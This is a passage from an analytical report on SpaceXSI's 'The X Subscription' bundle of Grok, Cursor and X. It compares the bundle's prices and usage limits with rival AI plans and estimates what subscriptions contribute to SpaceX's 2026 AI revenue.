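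Bundling can help a weaker product compete. Bakos and Brynjolfsson showed that a monopoly can earn more from a lower-quality product in a bundle than from a better one sold separately. Grok has this advantage in Cursor because subscribers have already paid for it, but a developer who finds Claude much better can switch to an editor that includes Claude.

### Posters, programmers and employers

SpaceXSI recommends Plus to posters and Premium to people who mainly want AI, which suggests that the two groups mostly don't overlap. This separation supports Stigler's argument, as long as programmers place some value on X and posters place some value on coding. But it weakens SpaceXSI's argument about one path from idea to audience, which depends on people doing both.

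Including X may make the plan worth less to some programmers. Bakos and Brynjolfsson warn that bundling can lose its advantage if some customers dislike part of the package, even if that part costs nothing to supply. A subscriber can ignore the checkmark, but someone who objects to X may not want to pay for a plan named after it.

Employers have more practical objections to the bundle. A company can easily explain why a programmer needs Cursor, but ad-free scrolling and higher-ranked replies benefit a personal account. The company keeps the code if the programmer leaves, but presumably not the X account. An accounts department might also question an expense claim for "The X Subscription" even if it would have approved one for Cursor.

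Companies may also worry about their data. After SpaceX moved to buy Cursor, HFS Research's *SpaceX takes market money and buys Cursor* advised customers to ask whether what Cursor knew about them could pass to SpaceX. Keeping an older Cursor plan wouldn't remove that concern, because it comes from the change of owner. But SpaceXSI asks subscribers to the new plan to combine their accounts, which makes the connection between a work tool and a social network more visible.

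Bakos and Brynjolfsson suggest selling different packages to groups with different needs, such as businesses and home users. SpaceXSI partly does this. In its launch announcement, it offers Enterprise customers one dashboard for Grok and Cursor, with no mention of X. But smaller companies on a Teams plan choose from the same Premium, Super and Ultra tiers as individuals.

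## What OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sell at similar prices

ChatGPT is the closest match to The X Subscription. OpenAI also sells a chatbot, a coding tool and an agent in one plan, and three of its prices ($8, $100 and $200) match SpaceXSI's. Its main plan costs $20, which is $10 less than SpaceXSI's. Anthropic's Claude plans start at $20 and include a coding agent, Claude Code.

| Price level | Plan | Chat | Coding tools and other agents | Extras outside AI |
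|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10 | The X Subscription Plus, $8 | Grok | Cursor at fixed settings | Checkmark, creator tools, fewer advertisements on X |
| Under $10 | ChatGPT Go, $8 | ChatGPT | Codex, without cloud tasks | None |
| $20 to $30 | The X Subscription Premium, $30 | Grok | Cursor with cloud agents, Grok Bot | Features of X Premium+ |
| $20 to $30 | ChatGPT Plus, $20 | ChatGPT | Codex with cloud tasks, ChatGPT Work | None |
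| $20 to $30 | Claude Pro, $20 | Claude | Claude Code | None |
| About $100 | The X Subscription Super, $100 | Grok | As Premium, more use | As Premium |
| About $100 | ChatGPT Pro 100, $100 | ChatGPT, with GPT-6 Pro | As ChatGPT Plus, more use | None |
| About $100 | Claude Max 5x, $100 | Claude | Claude Code, more use | None |
| About $200 | The X Subscription Ultra, $200 | Grok | As Premium, most use | As Premium |
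| About $200 | ChatGPT Pro 200, $200 | ChatGPT, with GPT-6 Pro | As ChatGPT Plus, more use than Pro 100 | None |
| About $200 | Claude Max 20x, $200 | Claude | Claude Code, most use | None |

The Pro prices come from OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, which also lists a $500 plan with faster answers. OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* listed Go at $8 and Plus at $20 in the spring, and *커서는 11월 12일 오픈AI 모델 끊기고, 코덱스는 월 20달러에 GPT-6.1 쓴다* (송, 2026) reported the same prices in October. The Claude prices come from press reports, a consultancy's study and a Reddit discussion, not from Anthropic.

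At $8, The X Subscription appears stronger for coding than Go. Its subscribers can use Grok 4.7 in Cursor, while Go runs Codex on GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's economy model.

At $30 the choice is harder, because ChatGPT Plus and The X Subscription's Plus tier together cost $28, $2 less than Premium. The two plans include ChatGPT, Grok, a checkmark on X and two coding agents, and the Codex extension can run inside Cursor. Compared with Premium, the buyer gives up Grok Bot, Cursor's cloud agents and three quarters of the Grok allowance.

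SpaceXSI's top tier, Ultra, costs $2,000 when paid by the year. A year of OpenAI's Pro 200 costs $2,400, because OpenAI bills Pro only by the month.

### Whether chat and coding share an allowance

SpaceXSI counts all usage against one weekly allowance, and OpenAI is moving towards the same system. Until December, Codex shared an allowance with ChatGPT Work, which handles longer jobs such as research reports, while ordinary ChatGPT conversations had separate limits, as OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* explains. A developer who used up the Codex allowance could still discuss a bug with one of ChatGPT's reasoning models.

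Keverenge (2026) reported in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* that ChatGPT conversations would start drawing on the Codex allowance in December, and that OpenAI would count tokens instead of messages. The change applies to Plus, Pro and Business plans. OpenAI has not said how large the combined allowance will be.

OpenAI doesn't count Instant chat, ChatGPT's quick everyday mode, against the allowance, so customers who use up the allowance on code can still ask ChatGPT simple questions. SpaceXSI makes no similar promise for Grok.

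Images and ordinary voice conversations also have their own limits in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*, so making fifty images doesn't reduce the time left for coding. The X Subscription counts images and coding against one shared pool, so making images leaves less for coding, but a programmer who never makes images can use the whole pool for code.

### Limits, resets and what happens at the end

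ChatGPT Plus has a five-hour limit and a weekly limit on coding, and the customer needs some usage left under both. OpenAI dropped the five-hour limit for several weeks in the summer and brought it back on 25 August, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users*. The Pro plans have only the weekly limit. Go has a monthly limit, according to OpenAI's *How resets work in Codex*.

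The freelance programmer who codes one week a month would lose the allowance for the unused weeks on ChatGPT Plus, as on The X Subscription, and could also have to stop in the middle of a long day. Go's monthly allowance suits that pattern better, but Go is a small plan with a small model.

OpenAI estimates that a Plus customer can send 5 to 45 messages with GPT-6 Astra in five hours, or 350 to 3,000 with GPT-6 Luna. These ranges are wide, and they can't be added up to a weekly total because the customer may reach the weekly limit first. But they show that a buyer might get only five Astra requests in a five-hour period. SpaceXSI gives no such figure for any tier.

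When customers of either company use up their allowance, they can buy credit, upgrade or wait. Codex can still finish the turn it is working on, within fair-use limits. OpenAI also sells some Plus and Pro customers an instant reset, which refills the allowance and starts a new week.

OpenAI also gives away resets, which aren't counted in its plans' normal limits. After delays in launching GPT-6 Astra, it gave eligible subscribers one reset on 3 September and another on 4 September, both of which they could save for later. On 7 September, it refilled their allowances automatically.

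### Other companies' models, and what Google and Microsoft add

Codex runs only OpenAI's models, as 송 notes. Cursor offers models from several companies but charges extra for the outside ones. Microsoft's GitHub Copilot is closer to Cursor's older plans, because customers can spend their included allowance on outside models such as Claude.

That allowance may not go far. TokenPlans quotes a Copilot subscriber who used a month's allowance, and almost $8 more, on two requests to Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its highest reasoning setting. Another thought the Copilot Pro+ plan, which came with 7,000 credits, needed ten times as many. These Reddit complaints resemble those of Cursor's customers.

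Google and Microsoft have more to offer outside AI. Google sells AI plans with online storage, and Microsoft sells its Copilot assistant with Word, Excel and the rest of Microsoft 365. An office worker may well value those more than a checkmark on X. OpenAI sells ChatGPT add-ins for Word, Excel and PowerPoint but has no office programs of its own.

Google's prices for heavy users are harder to compare. In April, The Decoder's *OpenAI halves its Pro price to $100 for heavy Codex users* said in its headline that the new ChatGPT plan undercut both Anthropic and Google. Anthropic already had a $100 plan, so the comparison can't have been about the monthly price alone, and it is a poor guide to what Google charges now. Google may also be stricter about how people use its plans. TokenPlans quotes a Reddit user who warned that Google would close the account of anyone who ran an outside agent on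 a Google AI Pro plan.

### The claim to be first

SpaceXSI's older X Premium+ plan already combined Grok, Grok Build and the paid features of X, and its SuperGrok Heavy plan could also include Cursor. These plans contradict the company's claim that The X Subscription is the first AI subscription to support the whole path from thinking and creating to building and sharing.

ChatGPT also covers "sharing", if that means publishing. Depending on the plan, a customer can use a feature called Sites to describe a website to Codex, check a preview and put the result online. It is less clear whether Sites came out before 12 October.

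Unlike a new website, X already has a large audience, and the ChatGPT and Claude plans include nothing comparable. Google owns YouTube and Microsoft owns LinkedIn, so either company could sell AI with better placement on a large network.

The code editor is less unusual than the social network, because Copilot also gives programmers a choice of models from several companies.

### Did rivals change their plans in response?

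OpenAI changed its limits shortly after the launch, but reports give other reasons for the change. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’* that on 29 September OpenAI introduced the $500 plan and said it would halve usage on Pro 200 from 30 October. On 30 October, it dropped the cut and announced it was doubling the limits on all three Pro plans. McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*, attributes the reversal to subscriber complaints.

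Not everyone got double. Pro 200 customers who still had the old, larger allowance simply kept it, and Plus customers got no increase.

The X Subscription launched between the two announcements and may have added to the pressure, but the dates alone don't show that it did. Keverenge connects the shared allowance to OpenAI's merger of Chat and Work, not to SpaceXSI.

There is better evidence that OpenAI was responding to Anthropic when it added its $100 plan on 9 April. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new $100 ChatGPT Pro plan targets Claude Max* (2026) described the new plan as a direct challenge to the Claude plan at the same price.

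### How much use the rival plans buy

FinOps LLM, a consultancy that sells audits of AI spending, published the most useful measurement of ChatGPT's allowance, *How much Codex does ChatGPT Pro include?*, on 27 September 2026. Codex records the percentage of the weekly limit a customer has used. The firm calculated what its requests would have cost at OpenAI's API list prices and divided that by the share of the limit they used. For example, if $20 of requests used 30% of the weekly limit, the full limit would be worth about $67.

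That was the median for ChatGPT Plus over the seven weeks from August onwards, which ranged from $61 to $81. The median over all 27 weeks measured was $115, because the value was higher before August. The firm thinks the allowance stayed about the same but the tokens got cheaper, because Codex's default model changed from one listed at $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written to one listed at $2 and $10.

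The firm recorded $640 of Codex use on the $20 plan in August, but four or five weeks at $67 a week would provide only $268 to $335. Free resets could explain the difference.

The firm did not test the Pro plans. It multiplied the Plus figure by 5 and 20, the multiples OpenAI advertised, to get about $335 a week for Pro 100 and $1,340 for Pro 200. It put the $200 Claude plan at about $1,860 a week, 39% more than its estimate for Pro 200.

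But in two outside comparisons, Claude cost 3.3 to 4.2 times as much as GPT-6 Sol for the same jobs. At the lower figure, Pro 200 would cover about 2.4 times as many tasks as the Claude plan (3.3 ÷ 1.39). At $100, the two companies came out about even.

These results partly support OpenAI's statement, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI has a new $100 ChatGPT Pro plan*, that Codex gives more coding per dollar than Claude Code on every paid tier. The doubling in October should have put Pro 100 well ahead of Claude at that price. But in November, OpenAI told customers that it had been recording too little usage for some requests to its GPT-6.2 models. Customers reach their limits sooner since the correction, according to Gupta's *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* (2026), and OpenAI did not say how much sooner.

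### Why "20x" and "50x" are not comparable

SpaceXSI advertises Ultra as 50 times the use of its $8 Plus plan, at 25 times the price. OpenAI sold its $200 plan, Pro 200, as 20 times the use of its $20 Plus plan, at 10 times the price. Both therefore offer twice as much use per dollar as their company's Plus plan. The multiples do not make Ultra 2.5 times as generous as Pro 200, because the two Plus plans are different products at different prices.

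The companies differ more at $100. If Pro 100 really gave 5 times as much use as ChatGPT Plus before October, it now gives 10 times as much for 5 times the price, which is again twice the use per dollar. SpaceXSI's Super gives only 20% more use per dollar than its Plus. A heavy user gets OpenAI's full volume discount at $100 but SpaceXSI's only at $200.

A multiple can also apply to one limit and not another. Anthropic calls its $100 and $200 plans 5x and 20x, which suggests a fourfold difference, but FinOps LLM found that the weekly limit on the $200 plan was only 1.5 to 2 times that of the $100 plan. A promotion in the spring briefly gave OpenAI's $200 plan 25 times the five-hour limit of Plus but 20 times the usage overall.

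Premium subscribers can roughly compare their plan with ChatGPT Plus by estimating the value of their weekly pool from one job, as described earlier. At each company's list prices, ChatGPT Plus gave $67 of use a week for $20 a month in September, so Premium would have to give about $100 a week to match it per dollar. The $52 pool in the earlier example is about half that. Grok may still be the better buy for someone whose jobs it can do with fewer tokens than ChatGPT.

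## What subscriptions contribute to SpaceX's revenue

Subscriptions to Grok and X bring in roughly $250 million a quarter, about 3% of the $7.56 billion in revenue that SpaceX's AI business reported for the third quarter of 2026. The largest part of that revenue comes from renting computers to other companies. The quarter ended on 30 September, twelve days before The X Subscription went on sale, so none of the quarter's revenue came from the plan.

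### The third-quarter results

SpaceX published its results on 20 October. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports revenue of $7.56 billion for AI, $5.25 billion for connectivity (mostly the satellite internet service Starlink) and $1.77 billion for space. Total revenue was $14.58 billion, 161% more than a year earlier, and AI accounted for just over half of it. The AI segment, which SpaceX now calls "Super Intelligence", includes X, Grok and the data centres.

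The company's operating income in the third quarter was $2.79 billion. Connectivity earned $2.37 billion of it, leaving about $420 million for AI and rockets combined. Rockets lost $662 million in the first quarter, so AI may have earned more than $420 million in the third if rockets lost money again.

| Quarter of 2026 | AI revenue | AI operating result | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0.82 billion | Loss of $2.47 billion | $7.7 billion on AI |
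| Second | $2.56 billion | Loss of $1.26 billion | $15.8 billion on AI |
| Third | $7.56 billion | Profit of about $0.42 billion, including rockets | $19.6 billion for the whole company |

The first-quarter revenue and loss come from SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended filing for its stock-market listing. Digital Applied (2026) is the source for the capital spending, and SiliconANGLE (2026) for the second-quarter figures.

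Capital spending pays for things that last for years, such as data centres and chips. A company deducts the cost from its profit gradually, so SpaceX could report a profit in a quarter when it spent more on equipment than it took in. Capital spending is still rising, and on the earnings call chief financial officer Bret Johnsen forecast $35 billion to $40 billion for the fourth quarter (Boucher, 2026, *SpaceX Q3 2026*).

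### Where the AI revenue comes from

Anthropic probably accounts for about half of it. SpaceX disclosed in its original listing document that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026. Three months at the full price come to $3.75 billion.

The second quarter gives an idea of how much the older businesses bring in. According to SiliconANGLE, computing contracts signed that quarter supplied $1.6 billion of the AI segment's $2.56 billion. The other $0.96 billion came mainly from advertising, subscriptions and data licensing. If that amount stayed the same, the third quarter divides roughly like this:

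| Source | Estimated revenue, third quarter | Share of AI revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for Anthropic | $3.75 billion | 50% |
| Advertising, Grok and X subscriptions, data licensing | $0.96 billion | 13% |
| Cursor, computing for Google and other customers | $2.85 billion | 38% |

The last line is what remains after subtracting the other two, so it also contains any growth in advertising or subscriptions.

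Cursor probably accounts for the smaller part of that remainder. SpaceX bought Cursor midway through the quarter, so it could count only the last 48 days of Cursor's sales. To bring in $1 billion in that time, Cursor would have needed sales of about $7.6 billion a year. At that rate, SpaceX would have paid less than eight times Cursor's yearly sales, a low price for a fast-growing software company.

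jmaietta (2026), in *Financial Review*, divides SpaceX's 2025 AI revenue into $1,844 million from advertising and $1,357 million from "AI solutions and infrastructure", which includes subscriptions and data licensing. These add up to the $3,201 million that SpaceX reported for the segment.

SpaceX reported that revenue from X and Grok subscriptions rose by $365 million in 2025, while data licensing revenue rose by $88 million and advertising revenue by $116 million. Some accounts present these increases as totals. Digital Applied, for example, lists $116 million as the segment's advertising revenue for the year.

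In the first quarter of 2026, subscriptions brought in $177 million more than a year earlier, about twice the average quarterly increase in 2025. Advertising revenue fell by $100 million over the same period, which SpaceX blamed on rebuilding its advertising system.

The best available figure for total subscription revenue is second-hand. Digital Applied cites a report by The Information that subscriptions were bringing in about $1 billion a year in February 2026. Such a yearly rate is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. That rate equals $250 million a quarter, or about 31% of the AI segment's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. By the third quarter, the same $250 million would have been 3%, because computing contracts had increased the segment's revenue ninefold.

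### Paying subscribers before the launch

X and Grok had about 6.3 million paying subscribers, according to Social Media Today. About 4.4 million had X Premium or X Premium+, and the other 1.9 million had a Grok plan. The newsletter chartingtherubicon, in *spacex s1 chart pack*, dates the count to 31 March 2026. Paying subscribers were about 1.1% of the 550 million people who used X or Grok each month.

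The subscriber count is consistent with the reported revenue. If all 4.4 million X subscribers paid $8 a month and all 1.9 million Grok subscribers paid $30, SpaceX would receive $92 million a month, or $1.1 billion a year. Some paid more for X Premium+ or SuperGrok Heavy, and others paid less for SuperGrok Lite or through a yearly discount. Revenue of $1 billion a year works out to about $13 a month per subscriber.

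That average shows why SpaceXSI might want to sell more $30 Premium plans. If all 6.3 million subscribers bought one, they would bring in $2.3 billion a year, more than twice as much as before. But most of them had chosen an X plan, and the closest new tier for an X Premium subscriber is Plus, which also costs $8.

SpaceX counted 89 million monthly users of Grok's AI features in December 2025 and 117 million in March 2026. That increase of 28 million was more than four times the number of people paying for either product, so most of the growth came from free use.

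None of these counts includes Cursor.

### What a million subscribers would bring in

A million people paying $30 a month for Premium would bring in $360 million a year before costs. That is about as much as revenue from X and Grok subscriptions grew in all of 2025.

A million Premium subscribers pay $90 million a quarter, which is very little for SpaceX's AI business. It equals 1.2% of AI revenue in the third quarter. A year of their payments would have covered about two days of AI capital spending in the second quarter. At the rate Johnsen forecast for the fourth quarter, it would cover less than one day of the whole company's spending.

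Anthropic's contract is worth $15 billion a year to SpaceX at the full price. SpaceX would need almost 42 million Premium subscribers to bring in as much. That is between six and seven times the number of people who paid for any X or Grok plan in March. Either company can cancel the contract before it ends with 90 days' notice. SpaceX could then use the chips for Grok, but subscriptions could not quickly replace the lost revenue.

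The $360 million is also new revenue only if the subscribers paid SpaceX nothing before. Many early customers will probably come from the older plans, and some of them will pay less than they used to. The next table shows how yearly revenue would change if a million people switched to Premium, assuming they all paid monthly at the normal web prices.

| Previous plan | Previous price per month | Change in yearly revenue |
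|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $360 million more |
| X Premium | $8 | $264 million more |
| Cursor Pro | $20 | $120 million more |
| SuperGrok | $30 | No change |
| X Premium+ | $40 | $120 million less |
| SuperGrok and Cursor Pro | $50 | $240 million less |

A million sign-ups could raise or lower SpaceX's revenue, depending on who signed up. Two new customers would make up for the revenue lost on three people who used to pay for both SuperGrok and Cursor Pro.

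SpaceX also gives up some advertising revenue when a subscriber sees fewer advertisements, but the amount is small. Its 2025 advertising revenue was about $3.50 for each of the 520 million people who used X or Grok monthly at the end of that year. Subscribers probably use X more than most people, but even if each was worth ten times the average to advertisers, SpaceX would lose about $35 a year in advertising revenue from someone who pays $360.

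### What subscribers cost

Computing is a much larger cost than lost advertising. SpaceX says spending on infrastructure and cloud computing rose by $412 million in 2025 because subscriber revenue increased. That revenue rose by only $365 million, so on those figures the growth in subscriptions cost more than it brought in, even before another $28 million in payment processing fees.

The first quarter of 2026 looked better, with subscription revenue up $177 million from a year earlier and the AI segment's cost of revenue (the direct cost of what it sells) up only $5 million. Processing fees and payments to people who post on X rose by a combined $89 million, but an accounting charge for older technology fell by the same amount.

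Cost of revenue may also leave out part of the cost of serving subscribers. SpaceX reports much of the depreciation on its AI chips (their gradual loss of value) as research and development. That item rose by $908 million in the first quarter. If some of those chips are also used to serve subscribers, subscriptions look more profitable in the accounts than they are. SpaceX does not publish a separate profit figure for subscriptions.

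The new plan's weekly limits could improve on the 2025 result, but its promise of more use per dollar could make it worse.

### The earnings call and the next results

SpaceX held its earnings call eight days after the subscription's launch. On the call, Johnsen gave the spending forecast and Musk said a merger of SpaceX and Tesla would be a "good idea", according to Wheatley (2026), in *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat*. The shares rose more than 8% in late trading that day as investors reacted to results that beat forecasts by a wide margin. The subscription had contributed nothing to those results.

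The fourth quarter is the first that can include revenue from the plan, for 81 of its 92 days. If a million new customers bought Premium at an even pace over those 81 days, the average customer would pay for half the period, and SpaceX would record about $40 million. That is 0.5% of the third quarter's AI revenue. A change in the price or timing of one computing contract could easily hide that amount, so the AI total will not show whether the plan has succeeded.

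Separate figures for subscription revenue, like those in the listing documents, would be more useful. SpaceX wrote in those documents that it manages its AI business for revenue and operating margin, not primarily to increase monthly users. By that standard, a large number of sign-ups would not be enough to make the subscription a success.

A new subscriber count would also be hard to compare with the 6.3 million from March. Cursor is now part of the same company, so including its customers would raise the total without any new sales. Someone who had both SuperGrok and Cursor Pro might go from two subscriptions to one, which would lower the count even though SpaceX had kept the customer.

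Cancellations will take longer to judge, because customers who switched on a limited-time offer may not decide whether to stay until they have to pay the normal price.
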